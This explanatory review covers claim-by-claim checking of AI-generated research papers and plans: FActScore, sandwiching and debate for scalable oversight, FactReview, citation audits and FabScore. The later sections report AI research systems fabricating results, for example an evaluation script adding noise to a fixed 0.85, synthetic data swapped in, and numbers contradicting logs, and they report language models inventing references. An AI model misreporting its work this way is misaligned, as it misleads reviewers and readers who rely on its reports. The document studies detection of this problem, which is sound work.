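# Decomposed evaluation of AI-generated plans and research papers

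## Claim-by-claim review and what it assumes

In claim-by-claim review, a reviewer judges a long text by splitting it into short claims, checking each one separately, and deriving a verdict on the whole from the results. Researchers developed the method's present form to fact-check the answers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and it works fairly well for that purpose. But AI systems now also write research papers and plans, and it is much less obvious that a paper or plan is sound whenever its parts are.

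### Why judge the work in pieces

AI-generated work is hard for people to check, most plainly because of its length. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 to have people check a single AI-written biography, because even a text of 110 to 150 words held 26 to 41 separate facts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent may also act faster than a person can review its work, or work in a field the reviewer does not know. When George and Stuhlmüller (2023) gave academic claims to non-expert contractors in *Factored Verification*, agreement among the contractors on which claims lacked support was only 38%.

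The general problem of supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided is called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a way to study it called sandwiching. Experimenters pick a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model, and specialists mark the result only at the end. In a simplified trial with ready-made answer keys, people who just chatted with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone. Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debates raised human judges'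 accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while AI judges weaker than the debaters showed no comparable gain in most settings. These gains are modest and may not last. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the success rate of every oversight method tested fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

Another approach to the same problem is to split up the work. Its best-known early advocate was Ought, a non-profit research organisation, which used the term "factored cognition" for breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can use 100 copies of its own. Ought asks which questions, if any, the person still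 couldn't answer.

Ought first had people split tasks into parts. In 2019 it switched to splitting the evaluation of finished answers, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Evaluation still took a lot of work. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes one evaluation that ran for more than two months and grew to 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people without reaching a verdict. Combining the parts can also lose information. The course summary *AGISF Week 4* gives the example of an OpenAI system that summarised the pages of a book, then summarised the summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. Most of the results were good, but the method could miss the book's overall plot.

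### The fact-checking procedure

Fact-checking is a friendlier case, since nobody needs the plot. FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues published in 2023, is the historical model; *ElementCheck* (2026), a recent successor, credits it as the first to fact-check long texts by atomic claims. An atomic claim is a statement short enough to judge true, false or unsupported as a single unit. The procedure splits a text into atomic claims a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and compares each with a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. Let sᵢ be 1 if the source supports claim aᵢ and 0 if it does not. Then:

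score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The score is the share of claims with support. A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answers, so refusals do not count. The test checks only whether Wikipedia supports a claim, which is weaker than checking whether the claim is true. A true statement that Wikipedia omits scores zero.

Min and colleagues had people apply this to biographies from three systems of the time. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. They then automated the checking. A program fetched passages from Wikipedia, and a language model decided whether they supported each claim. The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human scores, but this somewhat overstates how well they judged individual claims. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, yet the smaller model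 came closer to the human score for two of the three systems because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. Such errors don't matter when ranking chatbots over hundreds of biographies, but they do matter to a reviewer checking a single paper.

A worked example shows what the number captures. Min and colleagues print a four-sentence biography of Mary I of England, written by a language model. Here is one way to split it, with illustrative marks:

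| Sentence | Atomic claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary was queen of England; she was queen of Ireland; her reign began in July 1553; it lasted until her death | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | Her father was Henry VIII; her mother was Catherine of Aragon; Catherine was Henry's first wife | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | Henry annulled the marriage; Mary's status fell into doubt; she lost her place in the succession | 3 of 3 |
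| 4 | Edward VI was her half-brother; he succeeded Henry; this happened in 1547; Mary was officially illegitimate; she had to live with the humiliation | 4 of 5 |

The claim about humiliation concerns Mary's feelings, so suppose the checker finds no support for it. The biography then scores 14/15, or 93%, but it never explains how a woman outside the line of succession became queen, arguably the main thing a reader would want to know.

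Later methods also try to measure what a text leaves out. SAFE and VeriScore, both from 2024, extended the procedure beyond biographies, and evaluations that use them commonly report recall alongside the share of claims supported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) defines these measures for a text with T claims, S of them supported. Precision is S/T. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is a fixed number of facts expected from an answer. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. With K = 20, the paper's value for biographies, the Mary text has a recall of 14/20 and an F1@K of 0.80. Adding six true claims about, say, Henry's other wives would raise precision to 20/21, recall to 1 and F1@K to 0.98. The scores would rise even though the text still omitted Mary's route to the throne, because this kind of recall depends on how many supported facts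 the text contains, not on which facts the answer needed.

The padding problem occurs in practice. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers they scored with VeriScore, and all of these claims earned credit. Filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. Re-checking biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results lowered precision more, by about twenty points, and changed the ranking of the systems. VeriScore's verdicts on single claims were more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one. Where two human annotators agreed, it was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. George and Stuhlmüller found a similar pattern in 2023 when they reviewed about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of academic papers. They agreed with every "supported" verdict and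 66% of the "unsupported" ones. Claims that such a checker accepts are therefore fairly trustworthy, but those it rejects are worth rechecking.

### Three assumptions

To get from marks on claims to a verdict on a text, the procedure needs three assumptions:

- **Coverage:** everything that bears on the verdict appears among the pieces checked.
- **Separability:** a checker can judge each piece correctly without looking at the others.
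- **A combination rule:** there is a rule, such as an average or "all must pass", that turns the verdicts on the pieces into the right verdict on the whole.

The Mary biography lacks coverage. Min and colleagues say that their score measures precision and not recall, so a model can raise it by writing less. People are not good at noticing gaps either, since a missing piece gives them nothing to mark wrong. Ought (2020) had judges evaluate claims about film reviews, half of them true and half false. Experts laid out the evidence for each claim as a small tree of sub-claims and quotations, and each judge saw one step of a tree but never the review. Without evidence, judges did no better than chance. With two-level trees, and with cut-offs that Ought chose after seeing the data, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Under another plausible setting, it accepted nine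 false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked that some part of the claim had no evidence behind it.

The same experiment includes an example of separability failing. The false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations spoke of "rich kids" and "brats". Anyone who saw only those words might well agree with the claim. The full review made clear that the characters were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but that information was scattered through the text and did not fit into a short counter-quotation. A milder form of the problem is common in fact-checking, where a claim that begins with "she" can't be checked until someone supplies the name. Several methods restore some of the context that splitting removes. SAFE rewrites such claims so that they stand alone, and VeriScore reads the neighbouring sentences when it extracts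 them. Among the newest methods, *TriQua* (2026) gives the splitting model the original question and surrounding context, and *ElementCheck* keeps the whole sentence as its input.

FActScore combines the marks by averaging them, with every claim weighted equally. George and Stuhlmüller instead have a language model assign each claim a probability of being correct, then multiply these to get the probability that the whole summary is correct, on the simplifying assumption that errors are independent. Ought used a "weakest-link" rule, under which one bad step makes the whole argument fail. If fifteen claims are each 95% likely to be right, their average is 95% but their product is about 46%. The Mary biography scores 93% with averaging and fails under the weakest-link rule. The right rule depends on what the reader wants the text for.

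Biographies come close to meeting all three assumptions, which is largely why Min and colleagues chose them. Their claims are specific and mostly undisputed. Wikipedia covers the people sampled and rarely contradicts itself, so a reviewer can at least check it for omissions. A birthplace, a marriage and an office each make sense alone once the person is named. The facts in a biography usually don't all depend on any single one, so averaging across them does not mislead much.

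Claim-by-claim review still fits biographies imperfectly. When two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system. The team closely examined thirty unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that five were matters of opinion and that Wikipedia was wrong in one case. Some claims also depend on earlier errors. If a biography wrongly calls a person a footballer, claims about that person's goals cannot usefully be judged right or wrong, so the annotators had to set such claims aside as irrelevant.

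### Papers and plans as objects of review

AI systems now write documents much longer than biographies. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes the whole manuscript. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop with a 70% acceptance rate. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system that beat the best human results on 86 of 107 research problems and wrote 86 papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week trial in which agents in 35 laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data. Raters placed these studies above recent human preprints on rigour but below them on novelty, according to *No. 036* (Torres, 2026). The agents still needed human guidance, Times Higher Education reports in *Society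 of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026). Similar systems also produce plans. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), research agents go through a planning stage before any experiment, and *EffGen* (2026) turns a user's request into a list of subtasks for software agents.

The agents in the twelve-week trial kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Having people check every number would cost about $190,000 to $300,000 at the rate Min and colleagues paid in 2023, which was very roughly 10 to 15 cents per fact. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a number in an experiment is harder to check than a date of birth. This expense is a clear reason to automate claim-by-claim review of papers.

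A research paper consists of reported findings and the choices that produced them: what to measure, what to compare it with, which results to show and what to conclude. The findings split into claims quite well, but the choices often do not, because an experiment that the researchers ran and left out, or a comparison they never made, leaves no sentence to check. Coverage is therefore the first problem. The combination rule is also a problem, because a paper's claims differ so much in importance. A paper with 200 correct background statements and one false central result scores 99.5% on the FActScore formula. The central result is often a synthesis statement, which interprets several findings together and can be wrong even when every one of them is right. Reports by the AI research system Kosmos mix such statements with single findings. Framing adds a further difficulty. *When Honesty is Not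 Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the point about oversight in general that a reviewer may verify the right proposition and still adopt an interpretation of the evidence that someone else chose for them.

A plan is a sequence of steps towards a goal. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The separability assumption is doubtful for plans because whether a step is good can depend on other steps. "Train the model on the cleaned data" is a good step only if the cleaning has worked and left enough data, so a reviewer can't judge it from its wording alone. *EffGen* records this dependence by producing a graph alongside the subtasks, with an arrow joining two subtasks when one needs the other's output. Such a graph shows what each step needs, but a step may also undo a condition that another step relies on, which is called interference.

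Checking is harder too, because most of what matters in a plan hasn't happened yet and can't be looked up in a source like Wikipedia. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that step-by-step supervision has worked best where someone can verify each step's answer immediately, as in mathematics, and that open-ended agent work often lacks such answers. There is also no obvious rule for combining the results of the individual checks. Requiring every step to pass seems natural for a chain of steps, but a sensible plan also contains fallbacks, and a fallback that would fail does no harm if the step it backs up succeeds.

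## Splitting a paper into claims and checking its citations

A reviewer who wants to check a research paper claim by claim first has to decide what counts as one claim and where to look for evidence about it. A single sentence may describe a piece of software, report a measurement and assert that nobody has done this before, and each of those needs different evidence. How a biography is split matters little, because a fact-checker can look up most of the pieces in an encyclopedia.

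### Extracting the claims

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe a system that reviews machine-learning papers this way. They released it in April 2026 and have since revised it. A language model extracts the claims, under instructions that amount to the following:

- Keep claims that bear on the paper's contribution or on whether its findings are valid.
- Split a statement when its parts need different evidence.
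- Merge repeated statements of the same claim.
- Preserve the conditions that set a claim's scope.
- Record where the claim appears, what type it is, whether it is central, and what evidence would settle it.
- Never infer results that the paper does not contain.

FActScore cuts a text into single facts, whereas FactReview cuts only where the evidence changes. An invented abstract shows the difference:

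> Earlier work has found that short-term flood forecasts are least accurate for small rivers. We introduce RillNet, the first forecasting model to learn from both rain gauges and satellite images. On 40 rivers in Norway and Japan, its six-hour forecasts have 18% less error than those of the best existing model. The improvement comes mainly from the satellite images. We also prove that RillNet's error cannot grow faster than the error in its rainfall data. RillNet makes reliable flood warnings possible for small rivers everywhere.

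Suppose the authors cite one study for the opening sentence and use an existing model, M, for the comparison. The rules then give eight claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Short-term flood forecasts are least accurate for small rivers | The cited study |
| RillNet learns from both rain gauges and satellite images | The method section and the code |
| No earlier forecasting model does so | A search of the literature |
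| On 40 rivers in Norway and Japan, RillNet's six-hour forecasts have 18% less error than M's | The results table, and the logs or a fresh run |
| M is the best existing model | A search of the literature |
| The improvement comes mainly from the satellite images | A run of RillNet without the images |
| RillNet's error cannot grow faster than the error in its rainfall data | The proof and its assumptions |
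| RillNet makes reliable warnings possible for small rivers everywhere | Tests in other regions, and a standard for "reliable" |

The sentence that introduces RillNet yields two claims, one about what RillNet does and one about what earlier models failed to do, because the code can confirm only the first. The sentence about forecast errors also yields two, one about the 18% improvement and one about the strength of the model RillNet was compared with. The improvement means little if that model was weak, and only the literature can rule that out.

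FActScore would probably have split the claim further, into separate facts for the number of rivers, the countries and the six hours. That would do harm here, because the authors never tested the claim "RillNet's forecasts have 18% less error" without those conditions. The abstract's last sentence drops the same conditions. Read alone, it looks merely vague. A reader can see the real fault only by comparing it with the result it rests on, which covers two countries and one forecast length.

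Xu and colleagues ran FactReview on a 2019 paper that introduced CompGCN, a method for learning from networks of linked items. The paper claimed that CompGCN beat earlier methods on three tasks. FactReview split the claim by task and reran the code. On two tasks, the new results were close to the published ones and kept the paper's ranking. On the third, CompGCN reached 88.4% accuracy in the rerun and 89.0% in the paper, but an earlier method in the paper's own comparison had reached 92.6%. FactReview therefore marked the broad claim as only partially supported. The rerun was not really needed for that verdict, because the decisive numbers were already in the paper and splitting the claim exposed them. An ordinary AI review of the same manuscript largely accepted the claim as it stood.

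### Sending each claim to the right check

After extraction, FactReview sends each claim to one or more checks:

- **Literature:** search for work that could change the judgement, and read the relevant passage before relying on it.
- **Theory:** go through the assumptions and the derivation to find the step that establishes the conclusion, or fails to.
- **Experimental design:** ask whether the reported comparison supports the conclusion. If the authors credit one component with an effect, there must be a controlled comparison.
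- **Code:** trace the claim to the program and, where possible, plan an experiment, fixing the expected output and the conditions before running it.

FactReview extracted 116 claims from a test paper on generating 3D city scenes from text, and two of them show why the choice of check matters. The paper credits one module with the largest contribution to image quality, but its own results show that removing that module worsened a standard quality score by 4.49, while removing a different one worsened it by 15.38. The design check can catch this contradiction from the manuscript alone. The paper also claims that users can control the scenes through text, and finding the problem with that claim required running the program. When FactReview ran the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the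 image.

When several checks apply to one claim, FactReview's default is that the claim can count as supported only if at least two thirds of the checks, rounded up, return enough supporting evidence. A lenient setting requires only one such check, and a strict setting requires all of them. In every setting, an unresolved contradiction or a mismatch in scope blocks the label. An ordinary program applies these rules. When Xu and colleagues gave a language model the same rules and evidence, it wrongly approved nearly twice as many bad claims as the program did.

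### How well it works

The April version had a single case study, CompGCN. For the current version, Xu and colleagues assembled 300 papers, 52 of them AI-generated, and had annotators label claims in each. They compared FactReview with several other systems, including Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had the same verification instructions. The table covers 3,050 claims the annotators judged flawed or questionable and 4,033 they judged sound.

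| | FactReview | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims marked "supported" | 6.8% | 15.3% |
| Bad claims caught | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| Sound claims marked "supported" | 77.6% | 81.7% |

FactReview approves fewer sound claims than Codex does, but its advantage doesn't come only from approving fewer claims. Under the lenient setting, it approved 84.7% of the sound claims and still only 10.4% of the bad ones. It did slightly worse on the AI-generated papers than it did overall, approving 65 bad claims across 52 papers. A reviewer who trusted every "supported" label would therefore have accepted an average of more than one bad claim per paper.

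The evaluation is weak at the extraction step because FactReview's own pipeline proposed the list of claims, which annotators then corrected and extended. The annotators could easily have missed the same claims as the pipeline, so the results are poor evidence about what FactReview overlooks. Running the papers' code also contributed less than the system's design might suggest. Only 28 of the papers had code. FactReview completed at least one experiment for 14 of them and got usable evidence for eight, so nearly all of its verdicts are based on reading.

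A smaller study compared FactReview with ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience, who listed the claims in 36 papers before seeing any AI output. The students found an average of 68.3% of the valid claims pooled from both sources, and FactReview found 88.1%. In a separate test, students working alone found 5.6 known problems per paper in 96 minutes. With a FactReview report, they found 9.4 in 25 minutes, not counting the time taken to generate it. The gain is large even allowing for some bias in the list of known problems.

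### Extracting everything

*PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) is less selective. The system gives authors feedback on drafts, and it tries to extract every verifiable claim because "a claim that is never extracted can never be verified." It tags each claim with the kinds of evidence needed and sends it to matching checks, much as FactReview does. It starts with cheap checks of writing, figures and references, and reruns experiments last, only after the author approves the cost.

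The two approaches may differ less in practice than in their instructions. FactReview keeps only claims that matter to the paper, yet the full reference lists in its evaluation average about 120 claims per paper. Both approaches produce long output. PaperDoctor reported between 36 and 56 findings per paper, depending on the field, whereas a single human referee wrote about 7 for a conference and 16 or 17 for a *Nature* journal.

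Lin and colleagues asked 25 graduate students to judge PaperDoctor's comments on 30 of their own drafts. The students agreed that the problem was real in 70.6% of 1,299 comments, though the figure for individual drafts ranged from 23.5% to 97.0%. They rejected 27% of the comments from the surface checks but only 11% of those from the deeper checks on literature, theory and experimental design. They accepted 67% of the comments PaperDoctor labelled as errors and 71% of those it labelled as warnings, so its confidence in a comment did not help predict whether they would agree. These figures cannot show whether dense extraction achieved its purpose, because the students judged only the problems that PaperDoctor raised.

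*Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers* (Simeonova, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, compared the claims that Gemini 3 Flash extracted from machine-learning papers with lists made by people. The model found 99% of the primary claims, but only 75% of what it extracted was correct. Most of the errors came from splitting one claim into several or putting a claim in the wrong category. Over-splitting matters if the verdict is an average, because a claim split into five pieces counts five times.

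Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Validate Science?*, set a harder task with their benchmark CLAIM-BENCH, which has over 300 pairs of claims and evidence. A model must find the claims and connect each one to its evidence, which may be scattered across the paper. The six models they tested had serious trouble with this. The models did better when they worked in three passes or took claims one at a time, but this took more computation. Those models are now old, and newer ones probably do better. Still, the two results are consistent with each other. Finding the main claims is close to a solved problem, and working out what evidence supports each claim is harder.

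### Does the cited work exist?

Citations should be checked separately because they can go wrong in three ways. The cited work may not exist, it may exist but not support the sentence that cites it, or the citations may each be accurate but together misrepresent the field.

Claim-by-claim review is ideal for checking whether cited publications exist, because each reference either matches a real publication or doesn't, regardless of the rest of the paper. This check has also become urgent, because language models readily invent plausible references.

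Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A program looked up each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. For the rest, a language model removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search then found some of the remaining works.

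Even before chatbots, some real references failed such searches because of garbled titles or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess:

invented references ≈ unmatched references − unmatched references expected from the baseline

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few, mixed in with real ones. The method suits a whole literature better than a single paper, because a reviewer cannot use it to identify which unmatched references are invented.

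Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues counted individual cases of invented references in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that they checked about 97.1 million references and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers.

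The two audits find the same trend but differ on its scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice the Lancet total. According to Practical Neurology, the Lancet audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers. This probably explains part of the gap, because an invented paper has no identifier of its own. The Lancet audit also estimated how many of its detections were correct but not how many cases it missed. Its figures are therefore best read as a minimum.

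Human reviewers catch few invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, after three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 papers with invented references at language-processing conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

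Software should check whether cited works exist, but it can make errors in both directions. A failed search does not prove that a work is invented, so FactReview's instructions require it to consider whether the item might be a technical report or documentation. The opposite error, accepting an invented work as real, may become more common. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent publications that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. Their own audit accepted a title if several papers cited it consistently, so an invented reference could pass as real if enough people copied it.

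### Does the cited work support the sentence?

A reference can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for, so checking a citation requires reading the source. The main design question is how much of the source to read.

Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, begin with the abstract, which is short and usually free. They could retrieve abstracts for 94.9% of 412 cited papers but full texts for only 80.8%. A model compares the claim with the abstract and answers "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information". If the answer is "not enough information", the system fetches the full text, selects up to two long passages that most resemble the claim, and asks a different model to judge them:

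- verdict = the abstract verdict, if that is "supports" or "contradicts"
- verdict = the passage verdict, otherwise

Sadeghi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for abstracts and the older but more balanced GPT-4 for passages because the models have different biases. When an abstract did support a claim, GPT-5.4 still answered "not enough information" 33% of the time. That would be a problem in a final judge, but at the first stage it only triggers a closer look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite bias. When the abstract held too little information, it called the claim supported 34% of the time.

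DeepSciVerify settled 67% of claims from the abstract alone. Its Micro-F1 score, which here equals the percentage of correct verdicts, was 86.7, compared with 82.2 for the best model that read only abstracts. That is a difference of about four claims in a test set of 91. Because the system doesn't check the full paper after reaching a definite verdict on the abstract, it can miss restrictions that the abstract omits.

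RefVerifier, which Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *Ref Verifier*, built for peer reviewers, reads the full text from the start. It works in four stages:

1. Find the sentences that contain citations, and work out which words each citation covers. If a sentence gives one source for a method's accuracy and another for a rival's speed, each source has to support only its own half.
2. Check the reference against databases and look for a free copy of the full text.
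3. Find the passages that bear on the claim.
4. Return "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not enough information", with an explanation.

Obtaining the full text of cited papers is a serious obstacle. RefVerifier found it for 57.6% of 992 references, and its success rate was 86% in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy. On eight complete manuscripts, RefVerifier's verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. Most disagreements were mild, with RefVerifier choosing "partially supported" where the annotator chose "supported". Mocan and colleagues also point out a flaw in the dataset that Sadeghi and colleagues used. A language model wrote the dataset's contradicted claims by negating real sentences, and the obvious negations make those claims easier to detect.

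A harder test is to hide a bad citation in a paper and see whether a reviewing system detects it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 benchmark with 45 citation errors planted in 15 astrophysics papers and another 45 in 15 machine-learning papers. One edit changed a figure quoted from an earlier study from 14.3% to 16.5%. Another removed the words "for several leptonic channels", so that a result about some of the ways dark matter particles might annihilate seemed to cover all of them. A third described astronomical observations as the predictions of a simulation.

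The reviewing system Skepthical has a module that checks whether cited papers support the statements that rely on them. It selects the most important of these statements, one per 10,000 characters of the paper, up to ten. It then downloads the cited papers and gives each statement one of five verdicts: supported, weakly supported, partially supported, contradicted or unrelated. The model must base its verdict only on the cited paper, not on its general knowledge. A second round adds at most three statements that look suspicious.

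In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could have downloaded the same cited papers but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical caught 53.3%, while three systems that were not required to read the sources caught between 57.8% and 60.0%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the machine-learning literature well enough to catch many errors without reading the sources. If so, requiring a system to read the sources helps most in fields that the models have learned less well. Skepthical still missed about half the errors, perhaps partly because it checks so few statements per paper.

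These accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the three systems. But they are higher when the system is given a claim and its source, as in DeepSciVerify's test, than when it must find the faulty citation itself, as a reviewer must.

Even a perfect check of this kind can pass a baseless claim. Mocan and colleagues describe a case, documented by Greenberg, in which a claim about muscle damage with no data behind it spread through a network of 242 papers and gained authority through repetition alone. If one paper repeats such a claim and a later one cites it, a checker that compares only those two papers may well return "supported", because the cited paper does contain the claim. A reviewer has to follow the citations back to their origin to find that no data supports the claim.

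### Do the citations represent the literature fairly?

Suppose the RillNet paper cites five studies in which satellite images improved flood forecasts and leaves out seven in which they did not. Every cited study exists and supports the sentence that cites it, so the paper passes both checks above, but it still misleads its readers.

Splitting a paper into claims more carefully cannot reveal relevant work that the paper leaves out. A reviewer has to compile a list of relevant work from other sources and decide which items the paper should have mentioned. That requires judging which studies are comparable and which are good, and specialists can reasonably disagree.

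Software can help with the search. FactReview's literature check looks for outside work that would change the verdict on a claim. It seems to be the system's most useful check, since removing it lowered the share of bad claims that FactReview caught by 14.6 percentage points, more than removing any other check did. But the search starts from a claim in the paper, so it may well find a study that contradicts the claim about satellite images without showing that the bibliography as a whole is lopsided.

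Zhao and colleagues took papers with unmatched references, set those references aside, and compared the valid ones with the reference lists of similar papers. The valid references leaned towards more productive and more influential researchers. They call the evidence of a slant suggestive, and favouring famous authors is not the same as hiding contrary results. Still, the slant is visible only across many papers. With a single bibliography, a reviewer can't tell whether an AI tool favoured the famous names or whether those people did the relevant work.

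Claims of novelty are hard to split for a related reason. "RillNet is the first model to learn from both rain gauges and satellite images" is a claim about every earlier model, so one counterexample refutes it but no single source can establish it. PaperDoctor labels such claims "novel", "incremental" or "prior art exists". It can point to a document to support "prior art exists", but "novel" means only that a search found nothing, which also happens when the search used the wrong words or missed an obscure journal.

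FactReview sensibly replaces the universal claim with a narrower comparison. It finds the closest earlier work, describes the overlap, and states what difference remains at the scope the authors claimed. A reader can check that comparison, but it doesn't settle the more important question of whether the difference matters, because authors can make almost anything new by adding conditions. RillNet may well be the first model to combine rain gauges and satellite images for six-hour forecasts on small rivers in Norway and Japan, but whether that matters is a judgement about the field.

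Most existing systems do not make that judgement. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty out of their benchmark because it is hard to measure and generally has no clear right answer. Some of the students who tried PaperDoctor complained that it offered nothing on novelty or framing. Lin and colleagues want software to check what it can, and people to decide whether a question is worth asking and whether the result matters.

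## Checking reported results against code and logs

To check a paper's own results, a reviewer needs the code that produced them and the files it saved. FactReview seldom had the code. AI research systems can make this check easier than human authors usually do, because they do all their work on a computer and can submit their whole working folder with the paper. Three teams have used such folders to audit AI-written papers.

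### How FabScore works

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSCORE*, look for fabrication, which here means any mismatch between what a paper reports and what its data, code or logs show. The word implies nothing about intent, so a bug or a copying mistake counts as much as an invented number. Their system, FabScore, gives the paper and its folder to a coding agent, which works in four stages:

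1. Extract every number in the results tables, every numerical result in the text of the results section, and every figure. Skip duplicates and numbers that the authors chose, such as the length of a training run.
2. Read the code, data and saved logs without running anything. This settles some claims, because the files plainly confirm or contradict them.
3. Run the relevant experiments for the claims that reading could not settle.
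4. Give each claim one of six verdicts.

The extraction rules exclude any claim without a number in it, such as "significant improvement". Of the eight claims in the RillNet abstract, FabScore would check only the 18% reduction in error. The verdicts on that claim could come about as follows:

| Verdict | Meaning | How RillNet might earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data the paper describes | The code loads computer-generated rivers, not rivers in Norway and Japan |
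| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure | The code tests three-hour forecasts, not six-hour ones |
| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match the paper, but the number does not | The logs show a reduction of 8% |
| No code files | Nothing in the folder could have produced the claim | The folder holds no forecasting code and no logs |
| Insufficient evidence | Relevant files exist but do not settle the matter | A saved table shows 18%, but the code that made it is missing |
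| Verified | The code, logs or a fresh run support the claim | A fresh run gives 18% |

When a claim has several faults, FabScore records only the one that comes first in an experiment, so data fabrication takes priority over experiment fabrication, which takes priority over result fabrication. If RillNet's rivers were computer-generated and the logs also showed 8%, the verdict would be data fabrication. The count of result fabrications therefore understates how many reported numbers disagree with the logs.

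One of the team's cases shows why the agent reads the code as well as running it. The paper was a submission to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI systems as the main authors. Its results table lists a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5, for a method called BiCA, where success means reaching the goal within a set number of steps. But the evaluation script produces this rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, instead of counting successful attempts. A fresh run would again give something near 85%, so a reviewer who only compared the new output with the table would probably accept the claim. FabScore classified the claim as an experiment fabrication because the code does not do what the paper describes.

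Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the experiment fabrications by cause. In 44.6% of them, hardcoded or simulated values replaced part of the experiment, and another 24.0% involved a wrongly implemented formula or metric. Most data fabrications replaced real data with synthetic data. Most result fabrications contradicted logs that the system had saved. For example, one paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file recorded 2.2.

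### What FabScore found

Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 144 papers that came with code. The papers were Agents4Science submissions and the output of three automated systems, The AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS, the newest of the three. FabScore extracted 6,978 claims, verified half of them and judged 21.2% to be fabricated. In the table, "unverifiable" combines the two verdicts for missing or inadequate evidence.

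| Source | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 47.9% |

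Among the claims FabScore could settle, about 37% were fabricated in accepted conference papers and 64% in rejected ones. The table shows a larger gap, partly because FabScore could not check most of the claims in the accepted papers. Of the 27 accepted papers, 16 contained at least one fabrication.

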